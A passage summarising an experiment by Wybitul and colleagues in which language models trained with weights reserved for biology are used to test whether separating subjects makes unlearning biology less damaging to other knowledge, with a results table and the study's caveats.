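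One of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer were reserved for biology, to separate it from other subjects. During part of the training, articles on biology changed only the reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles without those weights. Six models were trained this way for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. More of this training increased the distance between biology and other articles in the last layer on three measures, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

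The researchers then applied three unlearning methods without specifying which weights were special. They compared the damage to other knowledge when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| How the method removes biology | Damage in the most entangled model compared with the most disentangled ones |
|---|---|
| Raises the loss on biology while training on other text | About 4 times as much |
| Pushes internal activations for biology in random directions | About 4 times as much |
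| Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times as much |

All three methods showed a difference in the same direction, but the 1.3-fold difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. The method that changes activations did little damage to any model, and under that method, the model with 20% special training did about as well as the most disentangled models. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, the models ranked in the same order under the first and third methods in the table, but in no clear order under the second.

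Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. Most obviously, it also concentrates knowledge of biology in a small set of weights, which could by itself make that knowledge easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level, although they repeated the unlearning with five random seeds. The experiment is still better evidence of a causal effect than the earlier comparisons, because differences in the data cannot explain its result.

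Entanglement here means overlap between subjects, not the mixing of latent factors. The measures compare two clouds of points, one for each subject, and do not test whether any factor has its own direction. A model could separate biology from geography well and still mix tense with number within both subjects.
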